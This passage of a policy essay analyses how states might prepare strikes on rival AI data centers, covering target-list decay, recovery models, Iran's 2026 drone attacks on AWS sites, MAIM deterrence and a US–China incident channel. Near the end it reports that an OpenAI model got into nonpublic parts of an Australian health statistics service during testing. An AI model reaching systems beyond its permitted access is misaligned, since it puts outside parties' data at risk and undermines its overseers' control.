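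The United States knew where Fordow was and what it did. Its main difficulty was developing a bomb that could reach the site, which took years. Most AI data centers stand above ground, where existing bombs could damage them. The main difficulties in striking them would be that an attacker might not know which ones mattered, and that the two countries with the most compute, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons.

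### What outsiders can see

Large AI data centers are hard to hide. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* describes them as fixed sites with known addresses that use hundreds of megawatts of electricity. It reports on a University of Maryland and Sandia National Laboratory study of the power, water and floor space of eleven leading sites in the United States and China. An intelligence service with its own satellites could presumably learn more, so finding the sites, the first step of target development, would be fairly easy.

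Working out what each site does would be much harder. A centrifuge plant enriches uranium and does little else, but a company can use the same chips to train a new model, run experiments or answer customers' questions. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a paper on compute growth and agreements to restrain AI, models an AI lab in which all uses of compute draw on the same chips. A company can therefore change what a cluster does from one week to the next without any visible construction.

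An attacker that found the right cluster would still need to know how far the training had got. AI development has no visible deadline like the expected start of the Osirak reactor. A company may discover a training method that gets more out of the chips it already has, and its own staff may not know what a new model can do until they test it. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* treats this as a weakness of MAIM. A government can hardly stop a project in time if it can't tell how far along it is.

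The attacker could also destroy the cluster without destroying the model. During training, companies save copies of the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, so that they can resume after a breakdown. If the latest copy is a day old and stored in another city, an attack destroys a day of training and a lot of expensive hardware, and the company can continue on other chips. Iran may have moved some of its uranium before the strike on Fordow, but it could not copy it the way a company can copy weights.

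A model's owner may not have the only copy. Wildeford argues in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that China could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to. If so, a complete list of American data centers would still leave out some places where the model could run.

Estimating civilian harm would also be difficult. American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) reports that more than half of US federal agencies are adopting AI systems that act without a human operator, and that such systems handle tasks in emergency response, transport, banking and healthcare. A cluster that trains models this month may be running some of those services next month. Planners would have much more trouble estimating how many patients hundreds of miles away depend on a building's computers than how many people work inside it.

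### How quickly a target list would age

The officers who studied Fordow could keep adding to the same file, but a list of AI data centers goes out of date because companies keep opening new ones. If a country's compute grows by a factor of g each year, and all the growth happens at new sites, a list that is t years old covers this share of the total:

**share still covered = 1 / gᵗ**

Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in early 2026 that the world's AI computing capacity had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. The table compares that rate with two slower ones.

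| Age of the list | Compute doubles each year (g = 2) | Compute triples (g = 3) | Epoch AI's estimate (g = 3.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 84% | 76% | 74% |
| 6 months | 71% | 58% | 55% |
| 1 year | 50% | 33% | 30% |
| 2 years | 25% | 11% | 9% |

If a rival's compute grew at the worldwide rate that Epoch AI estimates, analysts would have to update their list of its data centers about every 32 days to keep covering at least 90 percent of that compute. A single country's compute may grow faster or slower.

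The target list would be most out of date by the time it was needed most urgently. *Agreements Have a Clock* uses a forecast in which a lab working at full speed takes 18 months to get from a model that automates machine learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. If compute kept growing 3.3-fold a year, a list made at the start of that period would cover only about 17 percent of compute by the end. However, the 18 months are a modeling assumption, and nobody has observed a full transition of this kind.

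The formula probably exaggerates the problem, because companies also expand the sites they already have. If half of the growth took place at listed sites, a year-old list would cover 65 percent of compute instead of 30 percent. Large data centers also take many months to build, so analysts could add them to the list before the chips arrived.

The formula overstates an attacker's preparation because it treats all compute as equally important. An attacker trying to stop one model cares mainly about the cluster that trains it. A target list could cover 95 percent of a country's compute and still leave that cluster out.

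### Weapons and burial

The most direct recent discussion of weapons is in *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report by Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people at a wide variety of tasks. According to Wilkins's *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (2026), the report says that "data centers can be bombed with conventional munitions."

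Modern guided bombs could plausibly destroy data centers in ordinary above-ground buildings, so an air force that already has them would not need to develop a new weapon. A government that wanted to avoid open force could use cyber tools instead, but access to a rival's networks decays over time, as it does with other targets.

Data centers would be harder to strike if they were buried. The United Arab Emirates has considered building them underground since Iran's attacks, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. If a rival buried a cluster as deep as Fordow, few attackers would have a bomb that could reach it, and even the United States might need a new weapon to reach a deeper one.

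But a state that buries its clusters also loses time. Iran took about five years to build Fordow and start enriching uranium there. If AI computing keeps growing at close to its present rate, an underground hall designed for this year's largest cluster could be far too small by the time it is finished. Moving every AI data center underground would be even slower and more expensive.

A government might therefore bury one cluster for its most sensitive work and leave the rest above ground. That would protect the cluster from ordinary bombs, but foreign analysts would see the digging and could guess which cluster mattered most. They would still not know how far the work inside had progressed or where the copies were.

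### Iran's attacks on data centers in the Gulf

The 2026 war gave the first good evidence of what happens when a state attacks large commercial data centers. On March 1, the second day of the war, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) facilities in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain. Fortune (2026) reports that AWS said a drone had landed near the Bahrain site, while Help Net Security attributes the damage there to debris from a drone that had been shot down. Both accounts could be true if the drone that landed was already wreckage.

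The company reported structural damage, disrupted power, and water damage from firefighting. Businesses, financial institutions and government bodies lost services they relied on, according to The National (2026). AWS described a gradual recovery in the first days.

The Modern War Institute, a research center at West Point, reports that another strike damaged an Oracle data center in Dubai about a month later, and that Iran declared 18 large technology companies legitimate military targets. Iran also threatened a $30 billion AI data center in the Emirates, part of the Stargate project, but did not attack it.

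The early signs of recovery were misleading. On September 15, more than six months after the first strikes, AWS said it could not restore some of what it had lost. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that the company's Bahrain region was effectively offline. In the Emirates, AWS could not recover data that customers had kept only in one of its three "availability zones", separate groups of data centers meant to back one another up. Customers had to move their work to other regions, according to Hindustan Times' *Amazon's AWS unable to restore Bahrain cloud facility, one UAE data zone* (2026).

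In March, AWS mentioned only one damaged facility in Bahrain, but by September the damage there extended to several zones. Either later attacks added to the damage or the first count was incomplete.

CircleID's *AWS Says Iran Strikes Caused Permanent Customer Data Loss* points out that backups kept within one region can fail when an attack hits several facilities there. Customers who had copies in another country could carry on. The same would apply to model weights, and a company that has spent heavily on training a model has a strong reason to keep copies far apart.

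The attacks are good evidence that fairly cheap drones can put an ordinary data center out of use for a long time, but weaker evidence of how long repairs take. The war resumed in July, and Amazon had little reason to rush repairs within range of Iranian drones when it could serve customers from elsewhere. Haranas reports that Amazon had committed $220 billion to infrastructure in 2026, so losing a few sites in the Gulf hardly reduced its total capacity.

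The attacks are also poor evidence about AI development. They hit cloud data centers that served banks and other local customers, and no public report suggests that they delayed the training of a leading model. The Modern War Institute argues that Iran wanted to punish American companies and their customers, and to threaten worse. An attacker with that aim can choose any large site it can reach, but a preventive attacker has to find the right one.

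It isn't publicly known how much Iran had prepared. Iran hit the sites on the second day of the war, which suggests that someone had chosen them beforehand. But the addresses of large data centers are easy to find, so listing them might have taken only an afternoon.

### Forces against a nuclear-armed opponent

Iran could reach the Gulf sites with drones from its own territory. Most American and Chinese data centers are in their home countries, and the Modern War Institute says this protects them from all but the most aggressive attacks. An attacker would need long-range aircraft or missiles that could get past a major power's air defenses. Nobody has weakened China's air defenses in advance, as Israel had done with Iran's.

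The number of sites adds to the problem. The United States used about a third of its B-2s to attack two sites in Iran. Published analysis suggests that a serious attempt to slow a rival's AI development would involve several dozen targets, and a single site may contain several large buildings. A campaign on that scale would need forces from many bases and ships. Assembling them would take weeks, and the rival would notice.

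Retaliation is the larger obstacle. It already worried American officials in January 2026, when the opponent was Iran. China has nuclear weapons and a large force of conventional missiles that can reach American bases in the western Pacific, and the United States has fewer interceptors to protect those bases than it had before the war with Iran.

The formula for remaining preparation is a poor fit for defense against retaliation because it applies only to tasks that can be finished with enough time. The United States could move more Patriot batteries to Japan, but no existing defense could reliably stop a large nuclear attack on American cities. Leaders would have to accept that risk or give up the strike, and more months of preparation would not change the choice much.

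Companies that build clusters abroad give up some of this protection. A data center in the Gulf may belong to an American company and train an American model, but an attack on it is not an attack on the United States itself. The attacker would still be bombing a third country, which may have its own allies.

### A model of how much time a strike could gain

Whether this preparation would be worthwhile depends partly on how long a successful strike would delay the rival. In 2026, one researcher published a quantitative model of that delay for the United States and China, and estimates that even very large attacks on compute would gain between one and five years.

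The model starts with a level of AI capability that the attacker wants to prevent, such as superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly all mental tasks). It measures this level in *effective compute*, which combines the power of the chips with the efficiency of the software. A discovery that halves the computation needed to train an AI system therefore counts as much as doubling the number of chips.

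The author then combines a forecast of global compute growth with estimates of each country's share. The author assumes that China's share will fall from about 14 percent to 9 percent by the time of the strike, because the United States will partly cut off its access to foreign chips. The model also estimates how much software improves as researchers get more compute. Finally, the author removes some of the compute and measures how much later the country reaches the chosen level.

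| Scenario | What the attacker destroys | Result in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | The largest data centers alone | Very little delay, even if 90 percent of compute is lost |
| Minimal | The chip supply chain alone | A maximum delay nearly ten times as long, but much less if the attack comes late |
| Medium | Both | Not much more maximum delay, but late attacks work better |
| Maximal | Both, followed by 90 percent of new compute every month | Much longer than the others |

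In these scenarios, an attack in the last year before superintelligence delayed it by at most three years. The longer delays came from attacking earlier, when a government would have less evidence that the danger was real. Preventive strikes usually involve this tradeoff, but it is extreme here because the attacker can't point to anything like a finished reactor.

### Why the losses wash out

A simple calculation, separate from the model, helps explain why destroying 90 percent of a country's compute could make so little difference. Suppose the country's compute is growing 3.3-fold a year. An attacker destroys 90 percent of it in one night, but factories keep delivering new chips on the old schedule.

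The country would return to its pre-attack level after about six and a half months. A year after the attack, it would be roughly three months behind where it would otherwise have been, and after two years it would be less than one month behind. In a fast-growing industry, most of the chips that will exist in two years have not been made yet, so an attack on existing data centers can't destroy them.

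If the attack also cut deliveries to a tenth of what they would have been, returning to the earlier level would take about 23 months. Recovery time in the model therefore depends heavily on production. Attacking production would make the operation far larger, because chip production involves several countries and the attacker would be at odds with all of them.

The defender can recover some of the loss by pooling its surviving chips. In the model, the government gives the leading AI company nine-tenths of those chips and nine-tenths of all new ones, and the company uses them only for AI research. This nearly cancels the effect of a medium strike. After a weaker attack on the supply chain, the leading company could end up with more compute than if nobody had attacked.

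Suppose the leading company has 20 percent of its country's compute. The model assumes that customers at first take up 37 percent of the company's compute, which would leave it with 12.6 percent of the national total for research. An attack then destroys 80 percent of the country's compute. Nine-tenths of what remains would give the company 18 percent of the original total for research, more than it had before the attack. Everyone else would have almost none.

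### How far to trust the model

The model begins with the share of compute destroyed and doesn't estimate whether an attacker could destroy that much. At Epoch AI's growth rate, a three-month-old target list would cover about 74 percent of compute. If 80 percent of the attacks on listed sites succeeded, the attacker would destroy 59 percent of the country's compute. By the simple calculation above, the country would return to its earlier level in under five months. Destroying more would require a more recent list, more reliable attacks or a second round against a now fully alert defender.

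Other assumptions favor the defender. One is that the country keeps building data centers as fast as it had planned, although private investors and insurers might not want to back new ones after an attack. The author acknowledges this and suggests that the government might provide public money. If it didn't, or if it took a year to arrange the funding, the delay could be considerably longer.

Pooling would probably also be slower than in the model, where the government centralizes the chips in the same month as the attack. The surviving chips would be of different types and in many places, and the companies that own them might go to court. Engineers would need time to adapt their software. A government could shorten these delays by planning in advance, so preparation could speed up the defender's recovery as well as the attacker's strike.

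The results also depend on whether AI speeds up AI research. If it does, software may improve fast enough to make up for missing chips. If progress depends more on large experiments than the model assumes, losing compute would slow progress for longer. The range of one to five years is therefore a rough estimate based on uncertain assumptions. An attack on existing data centers gains little time if the defender can keep replacing them. This conclusion is more reliable because it follows from the growth rate alone.

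A delay isn't automatically useful either. *Agreements Have a Clock* distinguishes the danger of having a model in use, which builds up every month, from the danger of training a stronger one with unknown properties. During a delay, researchers can learn how to make the next step safer, but the danger from the model already in use keeps building. The paper also notes that compute keeps growing while a lab pauses, so the lab reaches later levels of capability with more chips than it would have had. Something similar could happen after a strike that left chip production intact.

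### Planning and rehearsing the decision

The CNAS report is mainly about how AGI could affect competition between the United States and China. Most of its advice is unrelated to strikes, such as its recommendation that the US government set up diplomatic channels with China on AI. Two of its nine recommendations resemble preparation for an attack, but they concern information and decisions rather than weapons.

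One preparation is to develop a technically sophisticated way of tracking the inputs to AGI and when leading AI systems reach important performance thresholds. This would shorten the time needed for detection before a strike. The other is to hold a scenario exercise on when and how the United States might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, which could shorten the time needed to decide.

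In the report, Stokes calls military strikes the most dangerous option and the one most likely to lead to war, according to the French article *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*. Wilkins quotes the report's suggestion that a country behind in the race could try to sabotage the leader's systems through infiltration or cyberattack, and that cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation.

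At an online event on September 3, a week after the report appeared, Stokes named the Defense Department and the National Security Agency among the agencies that should begin assessing what intelligence they would need to justify such extreme measures. He said policymakers could then "work backwards" from the nature of the technology, as earlier policymakers had done with nuclear weapons. The Star's headline, *US urged to consider military strikes to stop China achieving AGI first* (2026), makes the advice sound closer to a call for an attack than it was.

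Deciding in advance what evidence would justify a strike takes few resources and no ships or aircraft. It might also prevent a strike if officials discover that they could never get good enough evidence. But an evidence threshold set in peacetime can be wrong, and leaders may ignore it in a crisis, as commanders reportedly ignored warnings about old target data before the attack on Minab.

RAND, an American research organization, has already rehearsed some decisions of this kind in a series of exercises called Day After AGI, which *Infinite Potential* describes (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025). Participants face a fictional crisis that threatens American security or the economy and marks a step toward much more powerful AI. One person plays the national security adviser, and the group discusses what the crisis means and how the government should respond.

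Such tabletop exercises can reveal that officials disagree about the evidence or don't know who is in charge. A full-scale rehearsal like the one before Son Tay would hardly be possible for an attack on several dozen sites. Crews could practice flying the distance and working with tankers, as Israel did over Syria. But neither the crews nor the participants at RAND could rehearse what a nuclear-armed opponent would do next.

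In the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026, Congress directed the Pentagon to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by April 1, 2026. The committee's duties are to anticipate systems more advanced than today's, including AGI, assess what rivals are doing, and propose policies for the Pentagon's own use of such systems. Its work could help the government recognize a Chinese breakthrough earlier, but planning strikes is not among its stated duties. A combatant command would do that planning and would keep any such plan secret.

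## What preparing to strike AI data centers would tell rivals

A plan to attack a rival's data centers can influence the rival only once the rival learns of it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), the paper that introduced MAIM, gives the main argument for making the ability to attack known. Critics doubt that the threat would work, and a rival that learned of it might hide its project or hurry to finish it.

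### The argument for MAIM

The argument starts from what other states would fear. A country that builds superintelligence could lose control of it, which would endanger everyone, or keep control and perhaps gain weapons that nobody else can counter, possibly including ways to find missile submarines or stop incoming missiles. Its rivals therefore have reason to disable the project either way. On this argument, they could do so fairly easily, because large data centers are hard to protect from spies, hackers or missiles. If every state expects its project to be disabled, none should try to build superintelligence.

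The name echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without being destroyed in return. The authors describe a ladder of actions against a rival's AI project:

1. Espionage
2. Covert sabotage
3. Open cyberattacks
4. Physical attacks on data centers
5. Wider hostilities, including threats against things unrelated to AI

They consider physical attacks "likely unnecessary", since the lower steps might be enough.

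*Superintelligence Strategy* also says that governments would have to work to keep MAIM stable. It says they should explain the escalation ladder to one another in advance, so that nobody mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. They should build large data centers far from cities, and allow enough inspection for others to tell a dangerous project from an ordinary chatbot service. They should also agree not to fortify their clusters, on the model of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defenses and so left themselves open to retaliation.

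In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney treats MAIM as a forecast of what great powers will do and splits it into separate claims. The split is useful because the threat works only if several claims are all true. Suppose a rival has a 60 percent chance of noticing a forbidden project in time, a 50 percent chance of being willing to attack if it does, and a 70 percent chance of delaying the project long enough if it attacks. It would then stop the project only 21 percent of the time.

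Whether a 21 percent risk of sabotage deters a state from racing depends on what it hopes to gain. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) describe the view they oppose as a game between two states. A state scores 4 if it races alone, 3 if neither races, 2 if both race, and 0 if it holds back while the other races. If sabotage reduces the lone racer's score to 0, a 21 percent risk lowers its expected score to 3.16, still slightly more than the 3 it would get if neither raced. The risk would have to exceed 25 percent to make racing the worse choice in this case. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that only the order of the scores matters, so this calculation is only an illustration.

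### Can a rival see the forbidden activity?

Outsiders can find data centers much more easily than they can learn what the chips inside are doing. Hendrycks and colleagues worry most about "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without human help. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher that works 100 times as fast as a person. If these copies made progress only ten times faster, a year's work at the old pace would take about five weeks. A month-old spy report would then miss what used to be ten months of progress.

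In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, compares MAIM with the usual conditions for deterrence. These include a clear line that states must not cross and a way to detect anyone who does. He argues that recursion is a poor place for the line because it is hard to define and leaves too little time to react. An earlier limit, such as one on the size of training runs, would be easier to check, but it would also forbid more ordinary work, so governments would probably find it harder to accept.

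Hendrycks and colleagues list defining thresholds and watching rival projects among the problems that have no final solution, but they argue that the threat of sabotage gives states leverage to demand inspections. They cite the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries allowed unarmed observation flights over their territory. Because photographs would not be enough, they also suggest AI inspectors that would examine code on site and report only whether it broke the rules, an idea they call speculative.

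Even good inspections might miss the arrival of AGI. CNAS warns that it may emerge gradually and that nobody may be able to observe the change. Until inspections exist, governments will depend mainly on espionage, and a company that finds a foreign hacker in its network can't easily tell whether the hacker came to spy or to do damage.

### Would a nuclear power believe the threat?

The comparison with MAD is misleading in one important way, because under MAIM a rival may attack a country for what it is building, and must then face retaliation. A country that never launches an attack under MAD can expect the other side not to fire its missiles. RAND analysts Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr raised similar doubts in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025).

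American leaders seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s. Hendrycks and colleagues use the case to show how fear of a rival's future power can lead a country to consider preventive attacks. The case also shows how reluctant leaders are to carry them out. The United States held back even though China had no nuclear weapons yet, whereas an attack on a Chinese AI project would target a country that has hundreds of them.

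The best reply, from the CNAS report, is that a state could use cyberattacks instead of bombs. But according to *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* (Sulmeyer, 2026), cyberattacks have a weakness as threats because attackers have struggled to predict their effects, which have rarely been broad and lasting.

Secret sabotage is an even weaker warning, because a company whose training run fails may blame its own software and start again. The attacker would gain some time but would not deter anyone unless the victim learned of the sabotage, and telling the victim would bring back the risk of retaliation.

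How far a state would go depends on what its leaders believe about AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum include preventive war among the catastrophic risks of a race, and think it especially plausible if a state can't credibly promise not to use AGI to dominate others. CNAS is less sure that AGI would bring such power, since a country would still have to turn the technology into wealth, weapons and influence. A president who agrees with CNAS has much less reason to risk a nuclear war.

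Leaders would also have to decide whether to strike before they knew who was right. RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers produced with the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, raises the question of whether the ambiguous period before AGI is the most dangerous one. MAIM has to work during that period, when the evidence to justify an attack is weakest.

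### Would holding back be rewarded?

The economist Thomas Schelling explained in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that the threat "Stop or I'll shoot" works only if the person who stops can expect not to be shot.

MAIM could fail this test even if everyone took the threat seriously. A company that trains no forbidden model may still own a very large cluster, and a rival might attack it by mistake. If the chance of such an attack is 10 percent, the expected score for holding back in the earlier game falls from 3 to 2.7. Holding back would then be the better choice only if a state that races faced a risk of sabotage above 32.5 percent, instead of 25 percent. Bad intelligence therefore weakens deterrence both by letting some racers escape and by endangering states that obey the rules.

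Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum see a better reward for restraint: the other side may hold back too. They deny that a full race to AGI has already begun, and argue that one country's decision to race makes others more likely to join. They prefer cooperation, along with "perhaps carefully crafted deterrence measures". Cooperation is more plausible if the two countries are about equally advanced. If one were ahead, it would give up more by pausing, and might suspect the other of using the pause to catch up.

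### Would the delay be long enough?

In the quantitative model of strikes on compute, attacks in the last year before superintelligence caused delays of at most three years. Hendrycks and colleagues could reply that even a short delay may remove a country's lead. The CNAS study cites an estimate that the United States is only months ahead of China in leading AI models, according to 华侨网's *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心* (2026), a Chinese-language news report. If the United States led by seven months and sabotage delayed it by a year, China would be five months ahead.

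But this also gives the trailing country a strong motive to attack, and the leader a strong motive to retaliate in kind. If each set the other back a year, the leader would still be ahead, and both would have fewer working data centers. The threat of such an exchange might restrain them both, as MAIM predicts, but it might also lead one of them to attack before the other was ready.

*Superintelligence Strategy*, the paper that proposed MAIM, says the standoff is unlikely to last for decades and expresses hope that states will use the time to agree on inspections and a safer way forward. A year's delay could be very useful if negotiators were already close to an agreement, but nearly worthless if they had not started.

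### How a rival might respond to finding the plans

No government is publicly known to have learned that its AI data centers were on a rival's target list. The closest cases may be from China in the 1960s, when its leaders feared that the United States, and then the Soviet Union, would attack their nuclear program.

*Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000), by William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson, uses declassified files to trace the American discussions. According to Chinese accounts, leaders in Beijing debated in September 1964 whether to test a bomb soon or wait until they had built backup plants deep inside the country. Mao Zedong chose to test soon, and China exploded its first bomb in October. It also moved industry inland in a campaign called the Third Front. In 1967, soldiers began digging an underground plutonium plant near Fuling, in southwestern China, and the government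 abandoned it unfinished in 1984.

The Soviet threat against China in 1969, described in Michael Gerson's *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict* (2010), was more open. After Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border that March, a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official how the United States would react to an attack on Chinese nuclear sites. The threat led China, which had been refusing to negotiate, to agree to talks. It also made accidental war more likely, because China's leaders worried that the talks were a cover for a surprise attack. They left Beijing before the Soviet delegation arrived in October, and the armed forces went on alert.

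The table lists the main responses to preparations against AI, with the nearest precedent for each.

| Response | Nearest precedent | How well it fits AI |
|---|---|---|
| Spread out or bury clusters | China's inland and underground plants | Fairly well, but AI clusters become outdated much faster |
| Hide the work | Iraq's secret nuclear program after Israel bombed Osirak | Better for research than for large buildings |
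| Speed up | China's decision to test in 1964 | Plausible, but companies are already moving fast |
| Put chips under state control | Government control of industry in wartime | Mostly conjecture |
| Threaten retaliation | Iran's warnings to Gulf states in 2026 | Very likely |
| Negotiate | China's talks with the Soviet Union in 1969 | Possible if the rival believes that an agreement would protect it |

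Iraq is an imperfect precedent because it was responding to an actual attack. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argued in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that the bombing led Iraq to begin a secret weapons program, though one that took a slower technical route. A rival that had only found a target list would have less reason to respond so drastically, though it would have more time to do so.

Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that an underground data center would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in total. They conclude that burial is impractical, though a government might still attempt it for one important cluster.

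Spreading data centers across more sites is easier, partly because companies already do it for commercial reasons. An analyst who saw a rival build ten smaller sites therefore could not be sure that the rival feared an attack. Vogt and Kollars (2026), in *Data Center Warfare*, expect new data center hubs to change military planning, especially in the Indo-Pacific.

A government might instead take over the best chips and gather them in one place, to guard them more closely and finish its project sooner. But Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a single national project in the American desert would be easy to see from space and exposed to attack. A government might still accept that risk if it feared spies more than missiles, but otherwise it would do better to leave the chips where they were.

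Many security specialists also want to remove the vulnerability on which MAIM depends. More than 20 leaders and experts helped rank ways of making AI more secure for *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026). They rated a national strategy for deterring other states from stealing or sabotaging AI as most important. Some of the paper's authors disclose that they work for security companies that could profit from its advice, but the ranking still suggests that an American government might answer preparations against its data centers with threats of its own.

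A rival would probably combine several of these responses, as China did. In 1964 it sped up its test and moved plants inland, and in 1969 it prepared for war while negotiating.

### Reactions to the CNAS study

The public response in September 2026 to the CNAS study, published on August 27, is a small example of how talk of such preparations spreads. The study's summary recommends the scenario exercise but doesn't mention military strikes.

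The full report discusses strikes, including preventive strikes on data centers before China has AGI. Stokes wrote that agencies would have to work out which facilities to attack and with which weapons, and consider the danger of a general war. The press coverage of strikes therefore had a basis in the report, but the headlines became steadily less accurate.

| Source | What it says about strikes |
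|---|---|
| CNAS summary | Recommends an exercise and does not mention strikes |
| The Star's headline | The United States should "consider" strikes |
| OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026) | A think tank "proposes" strikes |
| WinFuture's *Irrer Vorschlag* (2026), a German technology site | A "crazy proposal" that the United States "should" bomb data centers |

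The OECD entry is in a database of AI incidents, and AI generated the text beneath its headline. The headlines also omitted the summary's recommendation to prepare to steal or reverse engineer AGI technology if China gets it first.

Critics objected to the idea itself. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight in Washington, said it would be extremely reckless to strike Chinese data centers over how China might use them in the future. He warned that such a strike could start a war between two nuclear powers.

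The most detailed Chinese response came from Hu Xijin, a former editor of the state-owned newspaper Global Times. He wrote that China should treat an attack on its data centers as a declaration of war and retaliate against American bases and data centers in the Asia-Pacific, and against the American mainland, according to 蕃新聞's *美智庫竟把「轟炸中國AI資料中心」列入選項* (2026), a Taiwanese report. He also called for a stronger nuclear arsenal. Hu said he wanted to prevent a war by making the consequences of an attack clear, which is close to the reasoning behind MAIM.

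Hu is well known but does not speak for the government. Peng Jiahao, a researcher at a Shanghai AI institute, also criticized the study in 看看新闻全球眼's *人工智能专家：妄言攻击中国数据中心因为美国急了* (2026), whose headline attributes the talk of attacks to American anxiety. 华侨网 noted that a think tank's report is not government policy, but said that discussing such strikes openly would poison the atmosphere. Neither 华侨网 nor the Taiwanese report quotes a Chinese official, and the foreign ministry appears not to have responded publicly.

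Beijing's silence is hard to interpret. Officials may have thought the study was unimportant, or they may have wanted to avoid a quarrel before Xi Jinping's visit to Washington later that month. The study did not stop the visit, which produced an agreement on AI talks. A similar plan from the Pentagon might have had a very different effect.

### What different preparations would signal

A rival would learn different things from each kind of preparation, and some would be much more alarming than others.

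| Preparation | A reassuring explanation | An alarming explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring of compute | The other side wants to avoid surprises or check an agreement | It is making a target list |
| Tabletop exercises | Officials want to understand a crisis before it happens | They are deciding when to attack |
| Cyber access | Spies want information | The attacker can sabotage training at short notice |
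| Force deployments | The forces are there to protect allies | A strike may be close |

Monitoring is the easiest preparation to defend, because a state needs it for almost any policy on AI, including a treaty. But the information that helps inspectors find a cluster would also help a military plan a strike on it. A government could make monitoring less threatening by inviting its rival to monitor it in return, or by giving some of the work to inspectors from both countries.

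Exercises are easy to hold, so they are weak evidence that a government means to attack, but they can still reveal what its officials are thinking. RAND has published accounts of its AGI exercises, so foreign readers can see that the participants discussed a range of crises and responses. If a secret exercise leaked, it might look worse than it was, because the rival would probably hear about the most dramatic option first.

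Cyber access is the hardest of the four to use as a deterrent, because a rival that learns of it can close it. A rival that finds it may also mistake its purpose, since such access can look like preparation for war, as Volt Typhoon's did to American agencies. In a war game described in CSIS's *Red Kraken*, the team playing China concentrated its cyberattacks on US West Coast ports and disrupted them for roughly three to five days. Chinese engineers who found American hackers in a data center would have to consider whether the access was meant for similar attacks in a war, as well as for sabotaging AI.

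Deployments are expensive and visible, which makes them more convincing. But American forces are already in the western Pacific, largely because of Taiwan and other allies. China would have little reason to connect a third carrier nearby with data centers unless Washington explained why it was there. That explanation would be a public threat against a nuclear power, and backing down from it would be embarrassing.

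The preparations that make a threat most believable are therefore also the most likely to provoke countermeasures. Monitoring and exercises carry less risk, but they give a rival little reason to restrain its AI program.

### The US–China AI dialogue and incident channel

Governments could reduce the alarm by explaining their preparations and agreeing on what to do when something goes wrong. The United States and China have begun to set up a way to do this, but they have not said that it will cover strikes on data centers.

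Trump and Xi discussed limits on AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to arrange further talks. Negotiators discussed AI during trade consultations in September, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). On September 25, at the end of Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced a regular dialogue and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents.

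The two governments describe the agreement in nearly the same words, as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The main difference is that the White House writes "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and China writes "AI". *Urgent* (2026), a notice from China's state news agency Xinhua, confirms the dialogue and the channel. The countries also agreed to speed up work on communication between their militaries in a crisis, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Military communication could be at least as important in a dispute over a strike, because military officers would be the ones watching for an attack.

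The channel was still unfinished in November. On November 11, The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that an upcoming dialogue in Shenzhen would create it. Six days later, the governments had not said publicly who would staff it, which incidents they would report or what the other side should do after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). It isn't publicly clear whether anyone could use the channel today.

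In June 2026, according to EconoTimes, an OpenAI model got into nonpublic parts of an Australian health statistics service during internal training and testing. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached individual patients' records. If a model had entered a Chinese ministry's network in the same way, Beijing might have suspected the US government. A quick message could have explained the accident, but only if Chinese officials knew whom to ask and believed the answer. Christopher LaRoche warns in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical event for an attack.

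A hotline also helps only if the other side answers. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defense minister declined a call from the American defense secretary. A hotline for AI incidents could fail in the same way, particularly if one country thought the other had caused the incident on purpose.

Broader assurances are still vague. At the Shenzhen meeting on November 19, Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on AI safety, while Trump opposed global rules, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Such a rule would not prevent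 either country from bombing a data center as long as a person was involved in the decision.

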